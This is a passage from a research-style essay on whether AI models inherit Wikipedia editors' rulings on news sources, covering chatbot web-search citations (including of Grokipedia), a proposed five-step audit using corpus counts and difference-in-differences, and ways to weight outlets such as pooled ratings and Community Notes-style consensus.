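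Models don't always copy raters' labels. Hernandes and Corsi found that GPT-4 labelled The Economist centre-right, although Media Bias/Fact Check placed it in the centre, and AllSides and Ad Fontes placed it slightly to the left. When asked to justify the label, the model cited the magazine's support for free markets.

Reports of lawsuits, corrections and prizes could teach a model which newspapers have good reputations. Models often explain a high rating by calling the site well established and reputable, so Yang and Menczer suspect that the models are summarising descriptions of outlets from their training data. Khan and colleagues tested a simpler idea, that models favour outlets whose names often appear in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards", by counting such documents in ten training corpora. Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had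 low counts and high rankings. Frequency alone is therefore unlikely to explain the preferences, though the counts don't distinguish praise from criticism.

**Fine-tuning.** Two of the models Khan and colleagues tested began as the same pretrained eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta fine-tuned one, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the other on the outputs of its own reasoning model. When they chose between articles, the standard deviation of their preferences was 19.0 points for Meta's version and 4.1 for DeepSeek's. Their pretraining was the same, including any Wikipedia text, so the difference must come from later training. This is the clearest evidence in these studies about any of the five explanations, but it shows only that fine-tuning can change how strongly a model favours some outlets and doesn't show where the preferences began.

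As in the experiment with random tags, a model might learn to discount a newspaper that often contradicts other text in the corpus. If Wikipedia's editors deprecated the newspaper for the same errors, the model and the encyclopedia would agree even though neither had influenced the other.

Published comparisons of a language model's source ratings with Wikipedia's perennial sources list are hard to find. D'Ignazi and colleagues may have come closest, but they used a purpose-built program to predict Wikipedia's statuses for sources and didn't test a chatbot's ratings.

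A first comparison would take little work, because Yang and Menczer have published their models' ratings, and a researcher could match the web addresses with those on Wikipedia's list. The most useful outlets would be those that Wikipedia and other raters judge differently. If a model's ratings of these outlets consistently matched Wikipedia's, the other raters would be a less likely explanation, but separating all five possible explanations would take experiments that change the training data. The comparison would also need newer models, since the most recent one in the studies of named news outlets is GPT-OSS 120B, from August 2025.

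## What changes when a model searches the web

When a chatbot searches the web, a decision by Wikipedia's editors can affect its answers even if the model has not been retrained. But the search can also bring up a source they have deprecated, because AI companies do not have to follow Wikipedia's list. In January 2026, for example, ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia, which Wikipedia's editors had already ruled out as a reference.

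### The steps of a searched answer

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, describe how these products usually work. The model interprets the question and may split it into several searches. The system then ranks the pages it finds and selects some of them, and the model writes a summary with links. A judgment about sources can enter at any of these steps:

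| Step | What the software does | How a judgment about sources can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into searches | The model may add the name of an outlet it favours, or answer without searching |
| Ranking | Finds pages and puts them in order | The search company may demote a site, or a publisher may have blocked the crawler |
| Selection | Picks the pages to use | The model may prefer some outlets, or the company may bar others |
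| Writing | Combines the pages with what the model learned in training | The model may discount a claim from an outlet it distrusts |
| Citation | Attaches links to the answer | The product may link to a more reputable page with the same claim |

Preferences learned in training probably matter most at the selection and writing steps, where the model can compare named outlets, as models did in Khan and colleagues' experiments. But Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can outweigh a source preference. Suppose someone asks about the invented bridge collapse, and the search returns Wikipedia's article, which blames corrosion, and four copies of the tabloid's sabotage story. A model could rate Wikipedia more highly and still repeat the sabotage claim.

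Links from other websites have some effect at the ranking step. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that they influenced which pages the engines retrieved, mostly for Gemini, but not which of the retrieved pages ChatGPT cited. Wikipedia editors who delete links to a deprecated newspaper might therefore make its pages harder to find, but the effect is probably tiny because Wikipedia marks its outgoing links so that search engines can disregard them.

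### Why citations are poor evidence about training

When a chatbot cites a deprecated newspaper, the link doesn't show where the answer came from. The chatbot may have learned the answer in training and searched only for a page to support it, or it may have had no information on the subject from training and copied the newspaper's account.

Citations also vary a lot even when the model stays the same. *What Drives AI Citations?* asked ChatGPT the same questions twice in one day and found that the cited pages overlapped by only 15% and the search queries by 2.7%. One citation is therefore weak evidence that a model has a lasting preference for an outlet. Consistent citations over hundreds of runs would be better evidence, but the preference could still come from the search index rather than the model.

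Search tools may differ less in the outlets they return than in the individual pages. For ChatGPT's own searches, 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results, but about half came from websites that did appear there. An audit of source preferences should therefore count websites as well as pages.

Citation counts also leave out answers that cite no website. These made up 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's in Zhang and colleagues' data. The researchers suggest that the engines may have relied more on the model's own knowledge in these cases. If so, training matters most in the answers that citation counts leave out.

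### AI search compared with Google and Bing

Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries on six AI engines (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode) and on ordinary Google and Bing. Most of the queries were based on topics that were trending in the United States in July and August 2025. About 13,000 were keywords from Google Trends and X, about 40,500 were related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

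The AI engines cited an average of 3.4 domains per answer, while the first page of ordinary search results had 7.3. Across all the queries, 37% of the domains appeared only in AI results, 38% appeared in both kinds, and 25% appeared only in ordinary results. These shares make AI search look more varied than it may be for any one user, because the researchers pooled six AI engines but only two ordinary ones, and Copilot alone supplied nearly half of the AI engines' citations.

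To measure credibility, they used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, rescaled to run from −10 to 10. Bing scored highest and Gemini lowest, and four of the AI engines fell between Bing and Google. But a few sites had a large effect on these scores:

- Bing's own site, bing.com, had a score of 6.3 and made up 28% of Bing's rated results. It alone added about 1.8 points to Bing's average (0.28 × 6.3).
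- Wikipedia had a score of −0.9 and made up 41% of Gemini's rated citations.

Gemini therefore did badly partly because it relied on Wikipedia, not necessarily because it cited disreputable newspapers. The researchers didn't compare the citations with Wikipedia's source ratings, so their results don't show how often AI engines use sources that Wikipedia has deprecated.

All eight engines leaned left on average by the same rater's political scores, and about 6.4% of the domains Gemini cited were on the far left. Zhang and colleagues call Grok the least neutral engine because only 16% of its answers had an average political score of exactly zero. This is a poor test of neutrality, since it treats an answer whose sources average −0.1 the same as one that cites only extremist sites.

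The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish domains that only AI engines cited from domains that only ordinary search returned. A site's popularity and its number of outgoing links were the most useful features. The classifier also had Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but they weren't among the six most influential features. The ratings cover mainly news sites, and the researchers filled the gaps with an average value, so the classifier couldn't have used them to tell most domains apart. Their absence from the top six therefore doesn't show that AI engines ignore reliability.

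### News citations in 2026

A chatbot that cites sources more often isn't necessarily more accurate about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models with instructions to cite any sources they consulted. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro, which cited pages least often (in 84.7% of its answers), was 93.7% accurate. In Hindi, the models cited pages less often and were less accurate, probably because the search found too little relevant text.

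How much news the engines cite seems to depend heavily on the questions. News outlets supplied 7.2% of the citations in OpenAI's Search GPT in *Answer Bubbles* (2026), but 31% of ChatGPT's in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026). *Answer Bubbles* also found that Wikipedia was the most cited domain in every system it compared. Search GPT cited it for 49% of queries and Google's AI Overviews for 28%.

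*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* also estimated how much each cited page influenced the answer's text, and encyclopedia pages had more influence on average than news pages. Wikipedia's rulings on sources therefore probably affect answers based on web searches mainly through its articles. If editors remove a tabloid's claim from an article, they remove it from a page that chatbots often consult and rely on heavily.

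AI search tools also often cite sites where users publish their own material, which Wikipedia's editors generally reject. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Reddit was the most cited site on Google's AI search and on Grok, and YouTube was the most cited on Perplexity.

A respected outlet can also be missing from answers based on web search without any known ban. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers from an Icelandic service in its web-search mode. None cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

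Developers may also come to rely on ratings that differ from Wikipedia's. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news answers, scores each cited source by its type and by whether a state controls it. RT and CGTN, both deprecated on Wikipedia, lose points for state control, but so does Al Jazeera, which Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable. A report in the Daily Mail, the best-known source on Wikipedia's deprecated list, would presumably get the same score as one in the Guardian, because both are journalism and neither paper is state-controlled. A company that tuned its chatbot to do well on this test would therefore have no reason to avoid the Daily Mail.

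### ChatGPT and Grokipedia

By 31 October 2025, four days after Grokipedia's launch, Wikipedia had filters to warn about or log new links to the site, according to The Chenab Times' *Wikipedia Declares 'Grokipedia' an Unreliable Source* (2026). The newspaper reported the deprecation in February 2026 but said the discussions had ended in late 2025. Editors objected that language models' output is generally unreliable and that some entries closely copied Wikipedia, so citing them would have meant using Wikipedia as a source for itself.

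In January 2026, the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then the latest model behind ChatGPT, more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times, according to 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* gives two of the subjects: the Iranian government's links to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell, and the British historian Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content was also appearing in answers from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

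The nine citations came from a small set of questions and don't give a rate for ordinary use. Rahul M (2026), in *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*, notes that they came up selectively, on obscure or sensitive topics. In March 2026, the marketing software company Ahrefs published a larger count covering several AI products. It found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and about 25 million of Wikipedia, or roughly one Grokipedia citation for every 70 of Wikipedia.

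The Guardian's test shows that a Wikipedia ruling doesn't keep a source out of ChatGPT's answers. It also shows that a citation can reveal little about a model's training. Grokipedia was less than three months old, and developers usually collect pretraining text well before they release a model, so GPT-5.2 had probably learned little or nothing from it, and the citations almost certainly came from live search.

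A search company can make a site much less visible without any ruling by Wikipedia. In early February 2026, search-marketing analysts reported a sharp drop in Grokipedia's visibility in Google's ordinary results and AI answers. There is no evidence that Wikipedia's decision caused the drop.

A model that searches the web gets the current version of a page, but that version may be months out of date. Grokipedia, for example, stopped updating its articles in April. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. Grokipedia hadn't added SpaceX's June stock market listing to its article on the company. Updates resumed in September.

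### How quickly a ruling can take effect

Suppose a Wikipedia article contains a false claim supported only by a deprecated newspaper, and an editor deletes the claim on Monday. A chatbot that fetches the article on Tuesday can use the corrected version, unless its search system has kept an old copy. A model that answers without searching can't reflect the correction until its developer trains it on newer text or replaces it, which can take years if developers reuse old datasets.

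Search can bypass a ruling just as quickly. If the newspaper publishes another false story on Wednesday, a chatbot could cite it the same day, even if no Wikipedia editor would accept it as a reference. For recent events, how the search company ranks pages and which ones the chatbot uses therefore matter more than anything the model learned about the story in training.

A model that learned to distrust CounterPunch from text collected before editors softened their ruling on the magazine might continue to distrust it. When the model searches the web, it could then pass over CounterPunch's pages as it selects sources. Search gives the model newer information but doesn't remove the preferences it uses to choose between pages.

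### AI-written pages in later training data

Chatbots sometimes cite pages written by AI, and the pages they cite may become training text for later models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate, so the 16% figure doesn't measure misinformation.

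However, such pages can separate a claim from its source. For example, Grokipedia could take a false claim from a blacklisted website. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it cites such sites more often than Wikipedia does. A chatbot could then repeat the claim and cite Grokipedia, and a blogger could paste the answer into a post without the link. If a web crawler later collects the post for a training corpus, a developer who has blocked both Grokipedia and the original website will still keep the blog post.

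Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* argues that the use of Grokipedia makes it more urgent for chatbots to name their sources, because Grokipedia's readers are less likely to find independent references for its claims. Naming sources would help the person who reads the chatbot's answer, but it would help a later model only if the people who copied the answer kept the links and the model's developer didn't remove them.

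## How a developer could test for inherited source judgments

An AI company could test whether its models have inherited Wikipedia's rulings on sources, because it has the training corpus, the filters and its older models. No company or outside researcher appears to have published a test that traces a deprecation decision from the noticeboard to a model's answers.

Brazilek and colleagues came closest to testing for inherited source judgments when they studied edits about animal welfare, but those edits didn't result from a ruling on a source. Khan and colleagues measured preferences between named outlets but say they did not determine what caused them.

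Research on retracted papers suggests that a model's answers can fail to reflect an official verdict. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise questionable studies 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. But this doesn't show whether the model had never learned of the retractions or had learned of them and not mentioned them.

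A developer could combine published methods into a five-step audit that would separate such possibilities.

### Step 1: Choose outlets and claims

The developer starts with outlets that Wikipedia editors deprecated after it had collected the data for one of its models but before it collected the data for a later one. It pairs each one with an outlet that editors discussed at about the same time but didn't deprecate. Outlets that editors never discussed are poor comparisons, because absence from Wikipedia's perennial sources list doesn't indicate whether an outlet is reliable, and because a long public argument might hurt an outlet's reputation whatever the outcome.

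The two groups should be similar in country, subject matter, audience, political leaning and ratings from other organisations. The comparison outlet's own status also affects what the test can show. The Daily Wire resembles the deprecated Daily Caller, but editors rate it generally unreliable, so comparing the two would show only the added effect of deprecation over that milder rating. Comparing the Daily Caller with National Review, on which editors have no consensus, would show more of deprecation's effect, but the two publications are less alike. Trying both comparisons would be sensible.

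The developer should then check whether the ruling changed the encyclopedia, because editors don't strictly enforce the list, as Triedman and Mantzarlis note. The reference risk score that Baigutanova and colleagues used can show whether citations fell, but the developer must also compare the articles' wording before and after the ruling, because the claims may remain even where the citations were removed.

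The developer then draws a random sample of claims from each outlet's archive, all published before the ruling. Fact-checkers who don't know which outlet made each claim sort them into confirmed, refuted and still disputed. Without this step, the developer couldn't tell whether a drop in belief made the model more accurate. The sample should include plenty of exclusives, since a model can learn non-exclusive claims from other newspapers. The evidence that settled each claim must also predate both models' training cutoffs. Otherwise the newer model might reject a claim because it had trained on the refutation.

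Many claims will be too obscure to test. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with seven or eight billion parameters recalled only about half of the Wikipedia subjects sampled. The developer can screen out such claims by asking the model about the people and events involved. It shouldn't ask about the claim itself, because editors' removal of the claim might be the reason the model doesn't know it.

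### Step 2: Count each claim in the corpus

For each claim, the developer counts the pages that assert it and the pages that reject it, both in the raw crawl and after filtering. The developer should also account for pages used more than once in training, and should separately count pages about an outlet's reputation, including copies of the perennial sources list.

If the filter keeps 30% of a deprecated newspaper's pages and 50% of the comparison newspaper's, the ruling may not be the cause, because the filter may give low scores to tabloid prose in general. A better test is to train one filter on the pages Wikipedia cited before the ruling and another on the pages it cited afterwards, then score the same articles with both. Lucy and colleagues have released their rebuilt filters, including one trained on Wikipedia's references.

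The developer also has to find out which version of each Wikipedia article the model read. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They searched nearly four trillion tokens of training text for near-copies and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. They also measured which month's versions each model predicted best.

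The resulting dates were often years earlier than the official ones. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its model best predicted versions from 2019, partly because newer web crawls still contain many old copies. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia text copied by other sites. A model with a 2023 cutoff could therefore have learned mostly from versions of articles that predate a 2021 ruling.

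### Step 3: Measure belief and source preference

All these tests should run with live search off, so the model can't look up the current article. Questions about belief shouldn't name the outlet, because naming it would make the answer also depend on how the model treats that outlet.

A developer needs more than one type of question, because a model may use a claim in one task and reject it in another. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Besides asking direct questions in different words, a developer can use the study's other tests, such as asking for estimates that would differ if the claim were true. A developer with access to the model's internal activity can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell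 true statements from false ones, and check how it classifies the claim.

A developer should report refusals separately from scores, because a newer model that refuses more often could get a different average score even if its beliefs haven't changed. Slocum and colleagues scored only the answers they received, and in one of their tests about recent events, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned model about a fifth of the time.

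To measure source preference, the developer gives the model the same text under two outlets' names, in both orders. The developer should compare each outlet with an invented newspaper, not with another outlet in the study. If a deprecated newspaper were compared directly with its comparison newspaper, a lower preference for one would mean a higher preference for the other, and the deprecation would appear to affect both.

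A model might also rely on a source it would never choose. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two texts to summarise and instructions to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable text came from Reuters, the unreliable text still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 29% of GPT-4o's. A developer could repeat this test with a deprecated newspaper's name on the unreliable text, then with the comparison newspaper's name.

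Measuring belief and source preference separately also helps find the cause. If the model learned from editors' changes to articles, its belief in particular claims should change even when no one names the newspaper. If it learned from discussions of the newspaper's reputation, its source preference should change, but its belief in the newspaper's old stories might not.

### Step 4: Compare models from before and after the ruling

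The developer now runs the tests on an older model and a newer one. It should confirm each model's knowledge cutoff by testing as well as from its records. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists an official cutoff of January 2025, while the model's stated cutoff was April 2024. The benchmark found two boundaries in the model's knowledge, in February 2023 and December 2024.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed method in *FinCutBench*. They ask a model 200 financial questions about each month, repeating each question three times without search, and find the month when accuracy falls to its lower level. But a model's financial knowledge may end at a different date from its Wikipedia text, so the developer should also date the Wikipedia articles directly.

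A newer model will differ from an older one in many ways unrelated to the ruling. The difference-in-differences method removes changes that affect both groups of outlets equally:

effect = (D₂ − D₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here D is the average result for deprecated outlets and C is the average for comparison outlets. The subscript 1 means the older model and 2 the newer one. The table works through three invented results:

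| Measure | Deprecated outlets, older → newer model | Comparison outlets, older → newer model | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in refuted claims | 40% → 28% | 38% → 33% | −12 − (−5) = −7 points |
| Belief in confirmed claims | 80% → 77% | 82% → 84% | −3 − 2 = −5 points |
| Wins against an invented newspaper | 46% → 37% | 48% → 45% | −9 − (−3) = −6 points |

In this example, the ruling made the model less likely to treat the deprecated outlets' claims as true, whether they were false or true. Whether the model became more accurate overall depends on how many claims of each kind people ask about.

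Lesci, Meister and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). They estimated how much training on a set of passages helps a model predict them by comparing its improvement on those passages with its change on passages outside the training data. The method assumes that, without the training, the model's performance on both sets would have followed parallel trends, and that the training has no effect before it happens.

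These assumptions are safer for passages than for newspapers. Passages usually come up in random order during training, but editors deprecate a newspaper because they think something is wrong with it, so its reputation may already be falling. Editors may also stop citing it while they are still arguing about it. As a check, the developer can compare two models that both predate the ruling. The estimated effect should be close to zero. If it isn't, the two groups of newspapers were already diverging.

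### How many outlets the comparison needs

The number of outlets limits this test more than the number of questions does. If s is the standard deviation of the changes among outlets in each group, and the groups have n_D and n_C outlets, the standard error of the estimate is:

s × √(1/n_D + 1/n_C)

If s is 12 points and each group has 20 outlets, the standard error is 3.8 points. The developer would then have about a 35% chance of detecting a real effect of 6 points at the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance would require about 63 outlets in each group. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated a little over sixty sources since 2017, so even a study of all of them would barely be large enough. The comparison can't isolate the effect of a single decision, such as the one on the Daily Mail, unless that effect is very large.

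Asking more questions about each outlet reduces measurement error but doesn't increase the number of outlets tested. Answers to ten rewordings of one question aren't independent, so *FinCutBench* groups questions about the same fact before testing for significance. The developer should also choose its main measures in advance, because comparisons across dozens of outlets and topics will produce some large differences by chance.

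### What else could change between two models

Crawler blocking could hide a real effect. Reputable publishers block AI crawlers more often than disreputable ones, and Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from recent collections and stopped collecting them. If a comparison newspaper disappears from the crawl, the newer model may become less likely to treat its claims as true too, and the gap between the groups will shrink. The corpus counts should show this, and the developer can drop outlets whose page counts changed sharply.

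An outlet's declining reputation is harder to control for, because the same bad press could influence both the editors and the model. Matching the outlet with one that other raters downgraded in the same year would help, but few such outlets may exist.

Fine-tuning can also change source preferences, as it did for the two Llama-based models that Khan and colleagues compared. The developer can avoid this problem by testing both models before fine-tuning them. Outsiders usually can't, because companies rarely release versions of their leading models that haven't been fine-tuned.

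A difference in model size can produce a false effect, because larger models tend to have stronger source preferences. Suppose the newer model is larger and doubles every outlet's distance from a 50% win rate. In the invented table, the deprecated outlets would fall from 46% to 42% and the comparison outlets from 48% to 46%. The formula would give an effect of −2 points even if there had been no ruling. The test therefore works much better with models of the same size and outlets that started with similar win rates.

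### Step 5: Retrain small models

Retraining is the most convincing test because the developer can change one part of the training data and keep everything else the same. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) gives the reason for using small models: in large ones, the effects of a corpus are entangled with those of mixed data sources, filters and training methods. Each of the following changes would test a different route:

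| What the developer changes | What a difference between the models would show |
|---|---|
| Use Wikipedia articles from just before the ruling in place of later versions | Changes to the articles affected the model |
| Remove discussions of the outlet's reputation, including copies of Wikipedia's list | The model learned the outlet's reputation from that text |
| Train the filter on pages that Wikipedia cited before the ruling | The change in citations affected which web pages the model read |
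| Remove the outlet's own articles | The outlet's presence in the corpus affected what the model believed |

For the first change, the developer should undo only the edits made because of the ruling, because replacing the whole encyclopedia with an older copy would also remove years of unrelated updates.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained a 572-million-parameter model on English, then continued training copies of it on Persian corpora with different amounts of factual text removed. It mixed in some of the original English and code so that the models would forget less. A developer could similarly start from one shared model, which takes less compute than training every version from scratch. But text that comes late in training may have an unusually large influence, so at least one comparison should start from scratch. Each version also needs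 several training runs, because chance differences between runs can change the answers.

Small models also need simpler tests. *It's All Training* (2026) trained one model with 600 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and another on educational documents. Neither could give valid answers to multiple-choice questions without further training. The developer can compare the probabilities such models give to the true and false versions of a sentence, instead of asking them whether a claim is true.

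Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation in small models helped to predict memorisation in larger ones, so tests of belief in small models may also help to predict the results in larger ones. Tests of source preference are less promising, because the effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with random tags was weaker in smaller models. A larger model could have a source preference even if a smaller one shows none.

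### Cases that separate the possible causes

A model can agree with Wikipedia without having learned from it, so the most useful outlets to test are those where other explanations predict a different result. For example, Wikipedia's editors treat the Daily Caller more harshly than the Daily Kos, although Lin and colleagues' expert score is slightly higher for the Caller. A model that trusted the Kos more would match Wikipedia and not the experts. One such pair proves little, because the model might lean left. The developer needs many pairs on which Wikipedia and the experts disagree, including some where Wikipedia's editors treat the right-leaning outlet less harshly.

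Ratings limited to a topic or period let a developer test for a more specific pattern. Wikipedia's editors distrust the Anti-Defamation League on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but not on American hate groups. A developer could attribute similar statements on both subjects to the League and to another advocacy group, then ask models to rate their credibility. If only models trained after the 2024 ruling rated the League lower on the conflict, that would be fairly good evidence that the ruling influenced them. However, the press covered the ruling widely, so the influence might have come from newspapers rather than Wikipedia.

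The developer could put different dates on the same CNET article and compare how much the model trusts each version. A drop in trust between 2021 and 2023 would be weak evidence of Wikipedia's influence, because the site's AI-written articles also caused a scandal outside Wikipedia. A drop between 2019 and 2021 would be stronger evidence, because a model would be less likely to pick up Wikipedia's October 2020 boundary from general criticism of CNET.

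Rulings that editors made by mistake or later softened are also useful. The accidental deprecation of 112 Ukraine is less likely than a deliberate one to reflect new complaints about the broadcaster. If models lost trust in CounterPunch after its deprecation in 2021 and regained some of it after editors softened the rating in 2022, a steady decline in the magazine's reputation couldn't explain the recovery. But these are only two outlets, and such a short change would be hard to detect in a corpus that mixes text from many years.

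A developer could compare one model's source preferences across languages, because Wikipedia's language editions treat some outlets differently. Baigutanova and colleagues found that the Chinese edition often cites huanqiu.com, a tabloid that supports the Chinese Communist Party, although the English edition classes it as untrustworthy. The Russian edition treats lenta.ru similarly. The developer could check whether the model's preferences differ more between languages for these outlets than for outlets that the editions treat alike. A larger difference could have other causes, because the English-language and Chinese-language press also disagree about huanqiu.com. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out inherited judgments, because a model can transfer what it learns in one language to another.

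### What outsiders can do

Researchers outside the AI companies can run much of this audit on models with published training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with its whole training corpus, which for the largest OLMo 2 model was 3.2 billion documents. Within about five seconds, the tool highlights unusual passages that also appear word for word in the corpus and shows up to ten documents containing each one. Many of the documents come with their original web address, so a researcher can often identify the newspaper.

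Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. OLMoTrace also misses paraphrases, which are common when newspapers report one another's stories. In the tests on computer code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it did far worse than another method on longer passages after the researchers renamed the variables. A researcher counting copies of a claim should therefore search for names, dates and several possible wordings. Infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace, can also count exact phrases in other indexed corpora.

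*LMEnt* (2025) solves part of this problem. It provides a copy of the English Wikipedia with 7.3 million labels for the people, places and things mentioned, so a researcher can find every passage about a politician, even those that use only a surname or a pronoun. It also includes small models trained on this text, with saved versions from different stages of training. A researcher could undo the edits that followed a ruling, train a matching model on the changed text and compare it with the original. But the existing models answered only 7.4% of general factual questions correctly, so the test would work only for claims about well-covered subjects. It also couldn't measure the effects of web filters.

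Outsiders can measure the beliefs and source preferences of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude if they can turn off search. They can't count the training text or retrain the model, and they can't run a before-and-after comparison once the company withdraws the older version. Anyone who hopes to study a future ruling should therefore record how current models answer questions about outlets that editors may later deprecate, and about a set of comparison outlets.

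## Ways to counterweight inherited judgments

Suppose an audit finds that a model distrusts a newspaper partly because Wikipedia's editors deprecated it. If the developer leaves the training data alone, the editors' judgment stays in the model. If the developer gives the newspaper more weight, it replaces that judgment, which the editors at least debated in public, with its own. Neither choice is neutral, but the developer can follow a procedure that makes it hard to pick the outcome it prefers.

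A developer could set a rule before calculating any outlet's weight, apply it to every outlet and publish the results. Outsiders could then check whether left- and right-leaning outlets with similar records received similar weights. If the developer keeps adjusting the rule until Fox News or the Daily Kos gets the expected score, the rule doesn't guard against uneven treatment.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | How it can fail |
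|---|---|---|---|
| Pool several raters | The weight of each outlet's pages | Access to ratings | The raters copy one another or share a bias |
| Require agreement across opposed groups | Which ratings and corrections count | Many volunteers, and time | Divisive subjects get no verdict |
| Check articles and claims | The weight of individual pages | Computing and fact-checking | The checker relies on outlets' reputations |
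| Keep each page's source and date | What the model can learn about a page's origin | Very little | The model relies more on reputations |
| Add excluded material | What the corpus contains | Licences and checking | False exclusives return |
| Fine-tune against repetition | How the model treats copies | A short training run | Inherited preferences remain |
| Let users choose sources | Which pages a search returns | Extra settings | Users choose only outlets they agree with |
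| Publish the rules and hear appeals | How the developer corrects mistakes | Staff time | Large publishers appeal more often |

### Pooling several raters

Combining several raters' scores is cheap, and it limits the influence of any one of them. But the result depends on who is in the pool. Take an invented newspaper whose articles supply 100 million tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, Wikipedia's ruling counts as 0.10, a panel of fact-checkers gives the paper 0.40, a ratings company 0.45, a politically balanced panel 0.60 and a survey of readers 0.75. The developer's rule is:

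passes over the newspaper's pages = 2 × median score

At a median of 0.5, the model trains on every page once, while at a median of 0.1, it trains on a fifth of them.

| Raters in the pool | Median | Passes | Tokens the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's editors alone | 0.10 | 0.2 | 20 million |
| Editors, fact-checkers and company | 0.40 | 0.8 | 80 million |
| All five | 0.45 | 0.9 | 90 million |
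| Company, balanced panel and readers | 0.60 | 1.2 | 120 million |
| Editors, two lists copied from theirs, fact-checkers and company | 0.10 | 0.2 | 20 million |

The newspaper is the same in every row, but the amount of its text in training varies sixfold. In the last row, three of the pool's five members repeat the same judgment. Using the mean instead of the median would change that pool's result to 0.46 passes.

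Pooling therefore moves the developer's discretion from rating newspapers to choosing raters. To limit that discretion, the developer could admit every rater that meets published criteria and count lists that copy one another as one. The developer could also show how each weight changes when any one rater is left out. For the pool of all five raters, leaving out one at a time gives weights between 0.85 and 1.05 passes, so no single rater decides the result.

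The hardest choice is probably whether to include the public. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that Republicans tend to distrust the American outlets that experts rate highly, so adding Republican readers to a pool of experts would partly cancel out the experts' ratings. But leaving them out would invite the accusation of bias that the pool was meant to address.

### Agreement across opposed groups

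Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, offers another way to combine people who disagree. Volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system looks for notes that people find helpful even if they usually disagree with one another. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula at its core:

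predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's position f_u and the note's position f_n lie on a scale that mostly matches left and right in politics. If conservatives like a note and liberals don't, the product f_u × f_n accounts for most of the difference. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's general helpfulness, which normally has to reach 0.40 for X to show the note.

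A developer could use the same calculation for newspapers by asking volunteers to rate sample articles. An outlet would then gain little from a large but one-sided following. Nobody appears to have set training weights this way, so the evidence comes from the notes.

Published Community Notes are mostly accurate. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that medical reviewers checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 97.5% were entirely accurate, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. Since 7% cited low-credibility sources, such as blogs or tabloids, at least 4.5% were accurate despite a poor source. One of the researchers said the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation, so harder subjects might produce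 more mistakes. On a wider range of subjects, *CommunityFact* (2026) found that labels based on helpful notes matched independent judgments in 90.3% of the cases it checked.

Coverage is much worse. X published only 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that people wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, or 11%, as Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports. Many of the rest simply had too few ratings, because the system pulls a note's score towards zero until enough people have rated it:

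i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

In this formula, k is the number of ratings and r is their average after the system adjusts for raters' generosity and politics. For the note to reach 0.40, r must be at least 0.47 with 50 ratings and at least 0.76 with 10. A newspaper with few readers would likewise need a higher average, however accurate it was.

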